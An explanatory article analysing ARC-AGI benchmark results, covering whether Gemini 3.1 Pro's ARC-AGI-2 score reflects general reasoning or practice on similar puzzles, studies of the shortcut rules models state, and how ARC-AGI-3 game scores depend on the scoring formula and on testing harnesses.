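| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5%, 23.5% | 16.8%, 13.5% | about 8 points |

The drop on ARC-AGI-1 is too large to be chance, since that set has 400 tasks. The drop on ARC-AGI-2 is less certain, at about nine tasks out of 120, but the score fell in both runs. Beger and colleagues conclude that training on ARC tasks had overfitted GPT-5.2 to the digits, and that its usual scores overestimate how well it would do on the same kind of problem in another notation.

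Besides overfitting, another possible cause is the tokenizer, which may join several punctuation marks into one token but keep digits separate, making the rows of the grid harder to line up. Symbols such as `#` and `&` also have special meanings in code, which could interfere. Swapping the digits with one another, so that every 3 becomes a 7 and so on, would be a cleaner test because the format of the text would stay the same.

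The experiment covered only GPT-5.2, and Beger and colleagues describe it as preliminary. If switching from digits to symbols cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by a third, as it did GPT-5.2's on ARC-AGI-2, Gemini 3.1 Pro would still score about 51%, 20 points more than Gemini 3 Pro scored with digits. An effect of that size would explain at most part of the jump.

However, changing the symbols detects only overfitting to the notation. A model that had practised millions of cropping and rotating puzzles could apply those operations to `#` and `!` as well, so a small drop in score would not show that the rules were new to it.

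### The gap between public and hidden tasks

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.1% on the public evaluation tasks, according to Imbue, which is 11 points above its verified 77.1% on the hidden tasks, although people found the two sets about equally difficult. The method used earlier to compare models gives a *z* of about 2.3, so a gap this large would arise by chance in about one test in 40.

This suggests that Gemini's training included some of the public evaluation tasks, or discussions of them. These tasks came out after the stated cutoff, so the material would have had to enter the training data later. Differences in how the two tests were run could also contribute. Land's system, which used other models, scored 76.1% on the public tasks and 72.9% on the hidden ones, a gap of only about 3 points.

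Memorising the public tasks would not have raised the 77.1% score, because none of them are in the semi-private set. Practice on invented puzzles would raise the public and semi-private scores by about the same amount. The 11-point gap between them is therefore evidence of exposure to the public tasks, but it does not measure how much such practice contributed to the verified score.

### Is practice a fair way to improve?

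ARC Prize publishes the training tasks so that developers can use them. A person who had never seen a grid puzzle would also benefit from some practice, and ARC Prize gave its human participants a tutorial.

A model still has to work out which operations apply to each hidden task, in what order and under what conditions. ARC Prize says reasoning models have made real progress. It says they have some fluid intelligence and can adapt to tasks moderately different from their training data, which is the ability that makes this new kind of overfitting possible.

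Language models that don't reason before answering provide further evidence that a model needs the ability to reason as well as familiarity with the format. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the latest of these models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, although that test's public tasks had been online for more than six years.

But practicing on several million invented tasks is very different from practicing on 1,000 training tasks. Extensive practice lets a company prepare a model for puzzles that were meant to rule out preparation. The same score is then weaker evidence of fluid intelligence, even if the company broke no rule. ARC Prize concluded that its future hidden tasks will have to differ in kind from anything the public can see.

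### What evidence would separate the explanations?

Google could settle most of the question by disclosing how many grid puzzles it used in training. The best experiment, which only Google can run, would be to train a second copy of the model on the same data without those puzzles and compare the scores. General reasoning would explain the jump if the copy scored close to 77%, and practice would explain it if the copy scored close to 31%.

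Outsiders could run weaker tests on both Gemini models. The important result of each test is whether the gap between the two models' scores shrinks, because that gap needs explaining.

| Test | If the newer model reasons better in general | If it mainly practised similar puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the digits among themselves | the gap stays about the same | the gap shrinks, if the practice always used the standard digits |
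| Put the same rules in another form, such as hexagonal grids | the gap stays about the same | the gap shrinks |
| Write puzzles with operations that no public task uses | the gap stays about the same | the gap shrinks |
| Compare how each model reaches its answer | more errors found and corrected | the right rule more often on the first guess |

New puzzles would need to be as difficult as the old ones. Beger, Yi and Mitchell wrote 50 puzzles by hand and gave them to Gemini 3.1 Pro and four other models, mostly at low effort. The models produced fewer correct grids on these puzzles than on the public ARC-AGI-1 training tasks. But the team estimated its puzzles were harder than those in ARC-AGI-1, and only two or three colleagues had tried each one, so difficulty as well as unfamiliarity could explain the drop. A larger study could give the old and new puzzles to the same group of people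 and keep only sets on which they scored equally well.

Swapping the digits would be the cheapest test. ARC Prize already has the hidden tasks and the software, and at February's prices a full run of both models would have cost about $212.

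## What does a high score show about abstract reasoning?

A verified 77.1% shows that Gemini 3.1 Pro can solve most unpublished puzzles of this kind. Whether the score also shows abstract reasoning depends on how the model solved them. It might have learned each rule efficiently from a few examples, or it might have practised so many similar rules that it had little left to learn. It might also have reached some right answers through rules the designers never intended.

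### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the 2019 paper that set out the theory behind the benchmark, Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor sign of intelligence because developers can build or train the skill into a system. A chess program can beat any person at chess yet be unable to learn draughts. Chollet therefore defined a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking account of its prior knowledge, its experience and how difficult the tasks were to generalise to. ARC Prize still uses this definition, and describes artificial general intelligence as a system that can match "the learning efficiency of humans".

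The invented puzzle with the corner cell illustrates the terms.

| Term | Meaning | In the corner-cell puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | how well the system does a task | completing the test grid |
| Scope | the range of tasks that count | all puzzles in this format |
| Priors | what the system knows before it starts learning | objects persist and can move |
| Experience | the information it then receives about the task | the three solved examples, and any practice on similar puzzles |
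| Generalization difficulty | how far the test differs from that experience | two cells move right, which no example shows |

Leaving out some weights, Chollet's formula is:

```
                                     skill × generalization difficulty
intelligence  =  average over tasks  ---------------------------------

priors + experience
```

Chollet measures priors and experience as amounts of information, where the information in something is the length of the shortest program that produces it. There is no general method for finding that program, so nobody can calculate the formula exactly for Gemini. The formula is more useful as a guide to what a test has to control.

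A benchmark score measures only skill. Suppose two models both score 77% on the same puzzles, but the first needed 10 units of priors and experience and the second needed 1,000. By the formula, the first is a hundred times as intelligent. Google has not disclosed how many grid puzzles Gemini 3.1 Pro was trained on, so outsiders know the model's skill much better than the priors and experience behind it.

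Training experience can greatly change a score. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, trained a small neural network from scratch on 1,600 grid puzzles. With three solved examples of each puzzle, the network completed 17.6% of new test grids. A network of the same design, trained on 24 examples of each puzzle, completed 77.4% of the same test grids. Eight times as many examples raised the score 4.4-fold, so the score per example fell by almost half.

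ARC-AGI-2 controls for one kind of experience, because every model sees the same few examples of each hidden rule. Beger, Yi and Mitchell use "experience" in this narrow sense when they apply Chollet's definition to ARC. On that reading, 77.1% is a fairly direct measure of how well Gemini learns a rule from about three examples. But training also teaches a model which rules to expect, and the benchmark can't control for that. ARC Prize itself warns that unlimited training data lets developers "buy" skill and hides how well a system generalises.

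The cost per task doesn't fill this gap, because Chollet's definition concerns how much information a model needs to become skilled, not how much computation it uses during the test.

In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, one speaker doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" reduces to efficient learning, but agrees that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence. That weaker claim is enough to make ARC scores interesting, but not to make them a measure of intelligence as a whole.

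### What Google, ARC Prize and sceptics make of the scores

Google treated the score as a measure of reasoning in general when it announced "more than double the reasoning performance". Google DeepMind was more careful in the model card, writing that the new model "significantly outperforms Gemini 3 Pro" on a range of benchmarks that require reasoning and multimodal understanding.

In December 2025, two months before Gemini 3.1 Pro came out, ARC Prize wrote that reasoning models had shown "non-zero fluid intelligence", but that their performance was still "tied to model knowledge". It thought these models could reliably automate a type of task if the underlying model knew enough about the subject and something could check the answers and provide feedback. Grid puzzles meet both conditions, because ARC data is common on the web and a model can test any candidate rule against the solved examples.

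ARC Prize contrasted this with human reasoning, which it said "is not bound to knowledge". That is too strong as a general claim, since few people could find the error in a proof from a field they had never studied. It is more convincing for grid puzzles, which members of the public solved after a short tutorial.

Sceptics say that companies have optimised their models for the benchmark and that high scores have changed little in practice. The Decoder similarly described the benchmark in a headline as "another casualty of relentless AI optimization".

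If Gemini's reasoning in general had doubled, its scores on other tests should all have risen. ARC Prize's position instead implies uneven gains, concentrated in areas where models have the relevant knowledge and can learn from checkable answers.

### Did Gemini's other scores rise too?

Google's own table allows a rough test. The last column below shows Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain as a share of the points Gemini 3 Pro missed.

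| Test | Subject | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Change in points | Missed credit recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | grid puzzles | 31.1% | 77.1% | +46.0 | 67% |
| BrowseComp | research on the web | 59.2% | 85.9% | +26.7 | 65% |
| GPQA Diamond | scientific knowledge | 91.9% | 94.3% | +2.4 | 30% |
| APEX-Agents | long professional tasks | 18.4% | 33.5% | +15.1 | 19% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | hard academic questions | 37.5% | 44.4% | +6.9 | 11% |
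| MMMU-Pro | images together with text | 81.0% | 80.5% | −0.5 | none |

Gains in points are misleading when one score starts close to the maximum. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved on Gemini 3 Pro by nearly three times as many points on Humanity's Last Exam as on GPQA Diamond. But Gemini 3 Pro had missed only 8.1 points on GPQA Diamond, compared with 62.5 on Humanity's Last Exam. As a share of the points missed, the gain on GPQA Diamond was larger.

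That measure also has problems when scores are near the maximum. The last few questions may be the hardest, or their official answers may be wrong. If 4% of the questions on GPQA Diamond had faulty answers, for example, the practical maximum would be 96%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro would have gained 59% of the points still available instead of 30%. Chance also matters more, because GPQA Diamond has 198 questions and a gain of 2.4 points amounts to about five of them.

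Despite these problems, the table shows improvement beyond grid puzzles. Gemini 3.1 Pro earned almost the same share of the points the older model had missed on BrowseComp as on ARC-AGI-2. But the gains were far too uneven to be described as "double the reasoning performance", and ARC Prize's position fits the results best. BrowseComp questions have short answers that are easy to check, so they suit training by trial and error. Humanity's Last Exam depends more on specialist knowledge, and Gemini 3.1 Pro is based on the older model, so it may not have had much more of that knowledge.

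The pattern is suggestive at best, because Google chose which tests to include, and a company can train for any well-known test.

The claim that little changed in practice is harder to assess. Gemini's success rate on the professional tasks in APEX-Agents rose from under a fifth to a third, which a user would notice, though it still failed most of them. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems where a score of 1 matches a human reference solution, Google DeepMind found that the average rose from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro to 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro with Deep Think. In one problem, the newer model cut a training script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human solution.

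Comparisons between companies give the sceptics more support. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 8 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on ARC-AGI-2, but Google's table shows it trailing Opus on GDPval-AA, which ranks models by the quality of their work on professional assignments. However, this is only one pair of models, and their order on ARC-AGI-2 could be due to chance.

### Do models find the intended rule?

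Benchmarks like these score only final answers. Beger and colleagues asked models to state the rule as well as complete the grid, to find out how they reach those answers. Melanie Mitchell, a member of the team, also sits on ARC Prize's academic panel.

They used ConceptARC, a 2023 collection of ARC-style puzzles meant to be easy for people. It has ten puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", and three test grids for each puzzle, or 480 grids in all. OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had one attempt at each grid. The team compared their results with answers and written rules from an earlier study of people recruited online.

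Team members then sorted the rules by hand. An *intended* rule captures the idea the puzzle's designer had in mind. An *unintended* rule also fits all the solved examples but relies on something else, so it is a kind of shortcut. An *incorrect* rule doesn't fit the examples. When four team members independently sorted 192 rules, any two agreed about 85% of the time.

In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects and keep those in between. A person and Claude both described the rule in almost exactly those terms. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stood for each colour, and remove the first two on the list. This rule happened to fit every example, but it treated the colour numbers as quantities when they are only labels, and it gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

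A model can also reach the right answer through a shortcut. In another puzzle, the correct answer is the colour in the middle of the input. Claude's rule was to find the rarest values, sort them and return the second smallest, which produced the right colour.

The table gives the results when the models received the grids as text and could run Python code. ARC Prize doesn't allow code in its own tests, but using code made little difference to the text results here.

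| Solver | Grids correct | Intended rule, as share of correct grids | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

o3 got a slightly higher share of grids right than people did. But about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. Overall, 55% of o3's grids were correct and came with an intended rule. For people, the share is 54% if every unclear or missing rule counts against them, and 67% if those rules were as good as the rest. So people were probably ahead on this measure, though the missing rules make the size of the gap uncertain.

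People's rules also used words like "object", "shape" and "line" much more often, while the models' rules more often mentioned cells, rows, columns and numbers. Part of this difference may come from the format, because people were shown coloured pictures and the models were given lists of digits. Nobody has tested whether people would use similar shortcuts if they were given the digits.

The rule a model writes may not reflect how it solved the puzzle. Beger and colleagues found that the answer followed from the accompanying rule in over 90% of the cases they examined. When they ran 48 of the grids three times, each model's overall share of intended rules hardly changed, but its rule for a given grid fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases. A model's use of a shortcut on one puzzle is therefore weak evidence of what it would do on the next attempt.

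### How much could shortcuts inflate a score?

Shortcuts often fail because a pattern that holds in the examples by coincidence need not hold in the test grid. In the same data, o3's grid was correct about 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule, but only about 55% of the time when it stated an unintended one.

A high score therefore limits how often a model can be using shortcuts. If shortcuts worked equally often on ARC-AGI-2, a model that used them on every puzzle would score about 55%, well short of 77.1%. A model that used the intended rule for half the puzzles and a shortcut for the other half would score about 76%. These figures are only illustrative, because ARC-AGI-2 allows two attempts and its rules have more parts, which should leave fewer coincidences to exploit. But they show that a model scoring in the seventies could still be using many shortcuts, while one scoring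 in the mid-nineties could be using very few of this kind at most.

The three models are also old by the standards of this field. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 3.8% on ARC-AGI-2, so we may learn little from its behavior about a model that scored 77.1%.

### Pictures instead of digits

When Beger and colleagues repeated the experiment with images of the grids, o3's score with Python available fell from 75.6% to 29.2%, Claude's from 55.0% to 6.9% and Gemini's from 60.4% to 5.8%. Without Python, all three scored below 6%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, and Python helped because they could use it to analyse the image.

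Their grasp of the rules declined less. o3 stated the intended rule for 57% of the grids as text and 40% as images, counting both correct and incorrect grids. Gemini stated it for 23.5% of the image grids, about four times as many as it completed correctly. Accuracy therefore overstated the models' understanding with text and understated it with images.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's 77.1% score measures its reasoning about grids written as digits. ARC Prize did not test whether the model could solve the same puzzles when they were shown as images.

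### Tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro's understanding

The closest thing to a repeat on newer models dates from September 2026, when Beger, Yi and Mitchell tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and two Chinese models. This time they did not sort written rules by hand. They reasoned that anyone who has understood a rule should be able to use it in several ways, and gave each model five further jobs for every puzzle:

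- write a Python program that carries out the rule
- judge whether each of five new pairs of grids follows the rule
- invent a new pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backwards from an output grid to a possible input

The models worked through the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and the team's own 50 puzzles, twice each. A program marked all the answers. Gemini ran at low effort with one attempt per job, so its results are lower than its verified 98% on ARC-AGI-1.

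| Job | Public ARC-AGI-1 tasks | Newly written puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the test grid | 89.1% | 45.0% |
| Write a program | 79.2% | 12.0% |
| Judge five pairs, all correctly | 75.9% | 19.0% |
| Invent a pair | 88.0% | 42.0% |
| Repair a pair | 85.8% | 32.0% |
| Work backwards | 88.2% | 50.0% |
| All five further jobs | 58.2% | 4.0% |

On the public tasks, Gemini completed the test grid more often than it could write a program for the rule. Poor coding explains very little of this gap. Its programs nearly always ran, and the unsuccessful ones usually produced wrong grids, which suggests a wrong or incomplete rule. But programs were held to a much stricter standard, because each had to be right on about 300 grids, while an ordinary answer had to be right on only one.

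The 58.2% in the last row is a better result than it looks. A model that did each job as well as Gemini, but whose success on one job was independent of its success on the others, would have passed all five on only 40% of the puzzles. People would also score lower if one mistake in five jobs counted as failure, but the study has no human scores on these jobs for comparison.

Beger, Yi and Mitchell also report that models "frequently contradict" rules that they have written down correctly. The counts for Gemini are lower than that phrase suggests. On public tasks for which its program was right, it misjudged 154 of 3,365 pairs, or about one in 22. On the new puzzles it misjudged 18 of 100. In these cases the model had the correct rule and failed to apply it, but such lapses were uncommon on familiar puzzles.

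The results on the new puzzles cast more doubt on Google's interpretation. Gemini completed 45% of the grids but wrote a correct program for only 12% of the rules. When judging pairs, it barely beat the 16% that a solver would score by always answering "doesn't follow the rule". It had particular trouble with mistakes that people had made or designed, accepting 60% of those wrong grids as correct, compared with 16% on the public tasks.

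The new puzzles were harder, which may explain part of the drop. But Opus 4.6 completed 64% of the grids in the same puzzles, although Gemini had been slightly ahead on the public tasks. Opus used about twice as many tokens on the new puzzles, which may account for its advantage.

### One right grid or ten?

Most ARC-AGI-2 tasks have a single test grid, so a model gets full credit for applying a rule correctly once. Mondorf and colleagues gave each of their 1,600 new puzzles ten test grids. They tested only models whose weights are public, which excludes Gemini. The best of these, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%.

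The puzzles did not cause most of the failures, because at least one model solved all ten grids in 69% of the puzzles. Shortcuts that work on only some grids would produce this pattern, and so would execution errors. A model that knew every rule but had a 10% chance of error on each grid would solve all ten only 35% of the time.

Results for individual concepts suggest that execution matters a good deal. In the earlier ConceptARC study, o3 beat people at counting puzzles, 80% to 61%, but lost on puzzles about cleaning up a pattern, 47% to 89%. The answer to a counting puzzle was often a single row or column, while cleaning up a pattern meant reproducing a whole grid. Mondorf and colleagues had solvers draw the count as coloured bars on top of the full grid. In that version, counting was the hardest concept for Qwen3.5-27B, at 33%. The models may be able to count but fail to draw the result.

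GPT-5.4 was similarly unreliable in the study by Beger, Yi and Mitchell. The team took 20 puzzles on which the model had passed all five further tasks and tested it ten more times on each, with new grids. It failed at least once on 15 of the 20.

### Evidence from inside the models

Researchers can also look for abstractions inside a model if its weights are public. Mondorf and colleagues recorded Qwen3.5-27B's internal activity just after it had read the third solved example of a puzzle. They measured how often two puzzles with the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, had more similar activity patterns than two puzzles with different operations. The figure was 62% in the network's first layer and peaked at 73% in a later one, compared with 50% expected by chance.

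Puzzles with the same operation may look alike, so the team repeated the comparison using only puzzles with similar layouts, sizes and colours. The peak fell by less than two points. This is some evidence of real abstraction, because the model grouped puzzles by what happens to the objects even when the rules and scenes differed. It grouped them less strongly, at 65%, by the broader concepts behind ConceptARC, such as "inside and outside".

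But the team didn't show that the model uses these groupings to solve puzzles. The team's own small network grouped puzzles by operation even more clearly, at 86%, yet after training on three examples per puzzle it completed only 17.6% of the test grids. A model can evidently represent the type of operation without working out the exact rule. Outside researchers can't look for such groupings in Gemini 3.1 Pro, because Google has not released its weights.

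## Did success on the puzzles carry over to unfamiliar games?

Very little of the success on the puzzles carried over at first. On 25 March 2026, five weeks after Google announced the 77.1% score, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the puzzles with small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.37%, the highest score in ARC Prize's first table.

That score understates what Gemini could do. The scoring rule gives little credit for slow progress, and the test software kept only part of a model's working from one move to the next. But later models scored far higher with the same kind of software, so the software was not the only obstacle.

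### How the games work

The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between moves, so quick reactions don't help. A model's instructions begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and don't explain what winning involves.

ARC-AGI-2 tasks come with solved examples, but in ARC-AGI-3 players have to gather evidence by trying things out. In the game cd82, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to work out that the aim is to recreate a target shown in the top left corner, which requires turning the container the right way before dipping it.

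According to the technical report *ARC-AGI-3*, there are 135 games: 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 private. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the controls, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games use no letters, numbers or familiar symbols. The designers deliberately made the hidden games different from the public ones, so that practice on the public games would help less than it could on ARC-AGI-2.

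### How ARC Prize scores a game

The score depends on how many levels a model finishes and how many actions it takes compared with people. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't count against the model.

```
level score  =  (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

                h = actions taken by the typical person who finished the level
                a = actions taken by the model

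game score   =  weighted average of the level scores,
                with weight 1 for level 1, weight 2 for level 2, and so on
```

An unfinished level scores zero, and the final score is the average over all games. The formula in the technical report applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a level score of 1.32, but the report's text and ARC Prize's documentation give the maximum as 1.15. A second cap stops a model from making up for unfinished levels by playing the others very efficiently. In a five-level game, a model that finishes four levels can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%.

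Suppose a model finishes three levels of a five-level game:

| Level | Weight | Person's actions | Model's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 24 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 80 | 6.25% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 4 | 25 | not finished | 0% | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 30 | not reached | 0% | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 1.69 and the weights to 15, so the game score is about 11%, although the model finished 60% of the levels. ARC Prize squares the ratio to penalise trial and error more heavily. It also stops a model that has used five times the human number of actions on a level, mainly to save money.

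### What does 100% mean for people?

ARC Prize (2026) launched the benchmark with the words "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." As with ARC-AGI-2, the human score is a group result. About ten members of the public tried each game once, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 plays of the 25 public games, and players finished every level in only 145 of them (42%). All ten players who tried the easiest game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried one of the hardest did. OpenAI later used the public records to estimate that the average tester would score 48%.

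The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by people who finished it, so those who gave up don't affect the baseline. A model that scores 100% has therefore matched typical successful players on every level, which is much more than the average participant did.

### Gemini's 0.37% and the later 0.51%

The Decoder reported the scores from the first version of the technical report. ARC Prize changed the scoring on 14 April, and the version dated 20 April has different scores.

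| Model | First version | 20 April version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.00% | 0.10% |

The original baseline was the second-best player on each level. ARC Prize found that one lucky choice could decide that player's result, so it switched to the median. It also raised the maximum level score from 100% to 115%.

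Some later accounts give 0.51% as the best score at launch. This is probably Opus 4.6's revised score, since the revised scores all end in zero and look rounded. Gemini was therefore first in the original table but second in the revised one.

The order means little either way. In a six-level game, finishing only the first level as efficiently as a typical person earns 1/21 of the credit, or 4.8%. If all 55 semi-private games had six levels, Gemini could have scored 0.37% by doing this in about four games and failing completely in the rest. Its lead over GPT-5.4 in the first table was about the credit for finishing one more first level.

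Gemini could also have reached 0.37% by finishing the first level of every game with 3.6 times as many actions as a person. The total doesn't show whether Gemini almost never understood a game or made a slow start on all of them.

### Does the low score mean Gemini could not reason?

One experiment suggests that Gemini 3.1 Pro can solve unfamiliar games when they are presented as text. In *DiG-bench*, Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026) rewrote five public ARC-AGI-3 games so that each position was a short string of text instead of a large grid. Gemini finished every level of all five without being told the rules. It averaged 29 steps per level, compared with 47 for people, though the medians were almost equal at 24 and 23.

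The rewritten games were not exact copies, because some of the original puzzles depend on space and shape. The test software also preserved Gemini's reasoning between moves, and some of the runs used a more elaborate harness. The experiment shows that Gemini could discover simple rules and goals by experimenting under favourable conditions, but because of these differences it doesn't show whether the text format or the better memory was responsible.

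Gemini did worse on the main part of DiG-bench, which consists of 70 new text games with less obvious rules. In one, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. In another, stepping over an underscore reverses the order in which the player must reach the goals. Gemini won 18 of the 70. When the team gave it a short description of each game's rules and winning condition, but no advice on strategy, it won 69.

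So Gemini could plan and carry out a solution once it knew how a game worked, but it often failed to figure that out. People had beaten every game at the first attempt, but this is again a result for the players as a group, not for each player. Most of the players enjoyed puzzles, and some spent more than an hour on a game.

Recordings of other models show how the search for rules can fail. ARC Prize examined 160 recordings with the help of AI coding tools and checked the findings by hand for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 had scored 0.18%. In the most common failure, a model noticed what a key did but didn't work out why that mattered. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth move that one key rotated the container and had seen the paint by its sixth, but it never combined the two facts. It scored zero on the game, which eight of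 11 people finished.

Models also mistook the games for familiar games such as Tetris or Breakout and wasted moves testing the wrong idea. Sometimes they won a level by luck. In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions using the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing shapes into place, and Opus got no further because it kept to that theory.

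Battleday and colleagues suspect that part of the difficulty of ARC-AGI-3 comes from reading a large grid. ARC Prize disagrees, and cites a test in which Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of one game without a harness but 97.1% with one from Duke University. The grids had the same format both times, so Opus could evidently get the information it needed from them. However, the harness let Opus write Python code to search and process its past observations, so it could have used code for some of the reading. On another game, Opus scored 0% with and without the harness.

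### The argument over memory

ARC Prize's standard harness treats every company's model the same way. It carries each written reply forward to the next move, so the model can leave itself notes. The model's private reasoning, which is usually much longer, doesn't carry over.

OpenAI objected to this in July, after its GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that Sol had to work out each game afresh at every move because it couldn't see its earlier thinking. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A single grid has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most about 42 grids. Some levels take people around 50 actions, which means a model could lose the start of a level before finishing it.

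OpenAI changed two settings so that Sol kept its private reasoning between moves and summarised old history instead of deleting it, which is called compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. The score was still below OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average person.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had just scored, but OpenAI tested Sol on the public games and ARC Prize tested Opus on the semi-private ones. The public games seem easier, since with the official harness Sol scored 13.3% on them and 7.8% on the semi-private games. The technical report also calls the public games easier, although ARC Prize's current testing policy calls them harder.

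A shared, minimal harness makes models easier to compare, and ARC Prize thinks a truly general system should be able to manage with its own notes. But people remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so a model that loses its reasoning after each move is at a disadvantage when compared with them. Chollet accepted general settings that are available to every customer, provided testers report them along with the cost, but he still ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark.

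ARC Prize then began testing models both ways. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that each company offers with its model. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, ARC Prize published these scores on the semi-private games:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

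With the Provider Adapter, reasoning effort hardly affected the score. Even with effort set to "none", Astra scored 34 points higher than it did with the standard harness at maximum effort. The "none" setting presumably left little private reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain probably came from better handling of the game's history.

The best Provider Adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best standard run. Both runs exceeded ARC Prize's $10,000 limit. At max effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

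News coverage often compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, points out that these scores come from different harnesses and acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison.

### Did the models improve too?

The official scores rose steeply before the Provider Adapter was introduced, and Astra's standard score continued the trend.

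| Model | Date in 2026 | Score with the standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (high) | July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | September | 62.7% |

The comparison between Sol and Opus is the least certain. The Decoder raises the possibility that ARC Prize accessed Sol through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had. The rise from Sol to Astra is more certain because both models come from OpenAI.

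The scoring rule exaggerates some of these differences. If a model goes from using four times as many actions as a human on a level to using twice as many, its score for that level quadruples, from 6.25% to 25%. Later levels also have larger weights, so finishing them adds more to the total.

Companies may also have trained their models on similar games. The Decoder considers targeted training a plausible factor in Opus 5's gain, which it says Anthropic did not explain. DiG-bench is a partial check, because its games were new and most remain private. In the same basic harness, Opus 5 won 50 of the 70 games and Gemini won 18. Opus was therefore better at discovering rules outside ARC-AGI-3 too, but it won fewer than three times as many games as Gemini, while its ARC-AGI-3 score was about 75 times as high.

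Battleday and colleagues suggest that AI companies now train models in so many different game-like environments that a new short game often resembles something the model has seen in training. If so, Opus 5's advantage on new games could come partly from training in a wider range of environments.

### Comparing scores on the two benchmarks

Similar scores on ARC-AGI-2 can go with very different scores on ARC-AGI-3.

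| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 | Harness for ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | 0.4% | standard |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 78.1% | 5.8% | not labelled |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% | not labelled |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.4% | not labelled |
| Claude Opus 5 (high) | 88.3% | 30.2% | standard |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.8% | standard |

ARC Prize's results list has a single column for ARC-AGI-3 and doesn't show which harness produced each score. The column must include some Provider Adapter runs, because GPT-6 appears there with 99.95%. Sonnet 5.5 came out in late September, after ARC Prize had started using both harnesses, so its 72.4% may well come from the Provider Adapter. The DeepSeek and Inkling scores could come from either harness.

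Even if Sonnet had the adapter and DeepSeek did not, the harness probably wouldn't explain the whole gap between them. OpenAI's two settings multiplied Sol's score on the public games by 2.9. The same improvement would take DeepSeek from 5.8% to about 17%, still far below Sonnet. The adapter multiplied Astra's score at low effort by 5.6, but even that would take DeepSeek only to 33%. However, the harness's effect varies too much between models to rule out that it explains the whole gap.

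The harness matters more in the comparison between Sol and Opus 5. Sol scored four points higher than Opus on the puzzles but only about a quarter of Opus's score on the games. If OpenAI's settings had also tripled Sol's official game score, it would have reached about 23%, much closer to Opus's 30.2%.

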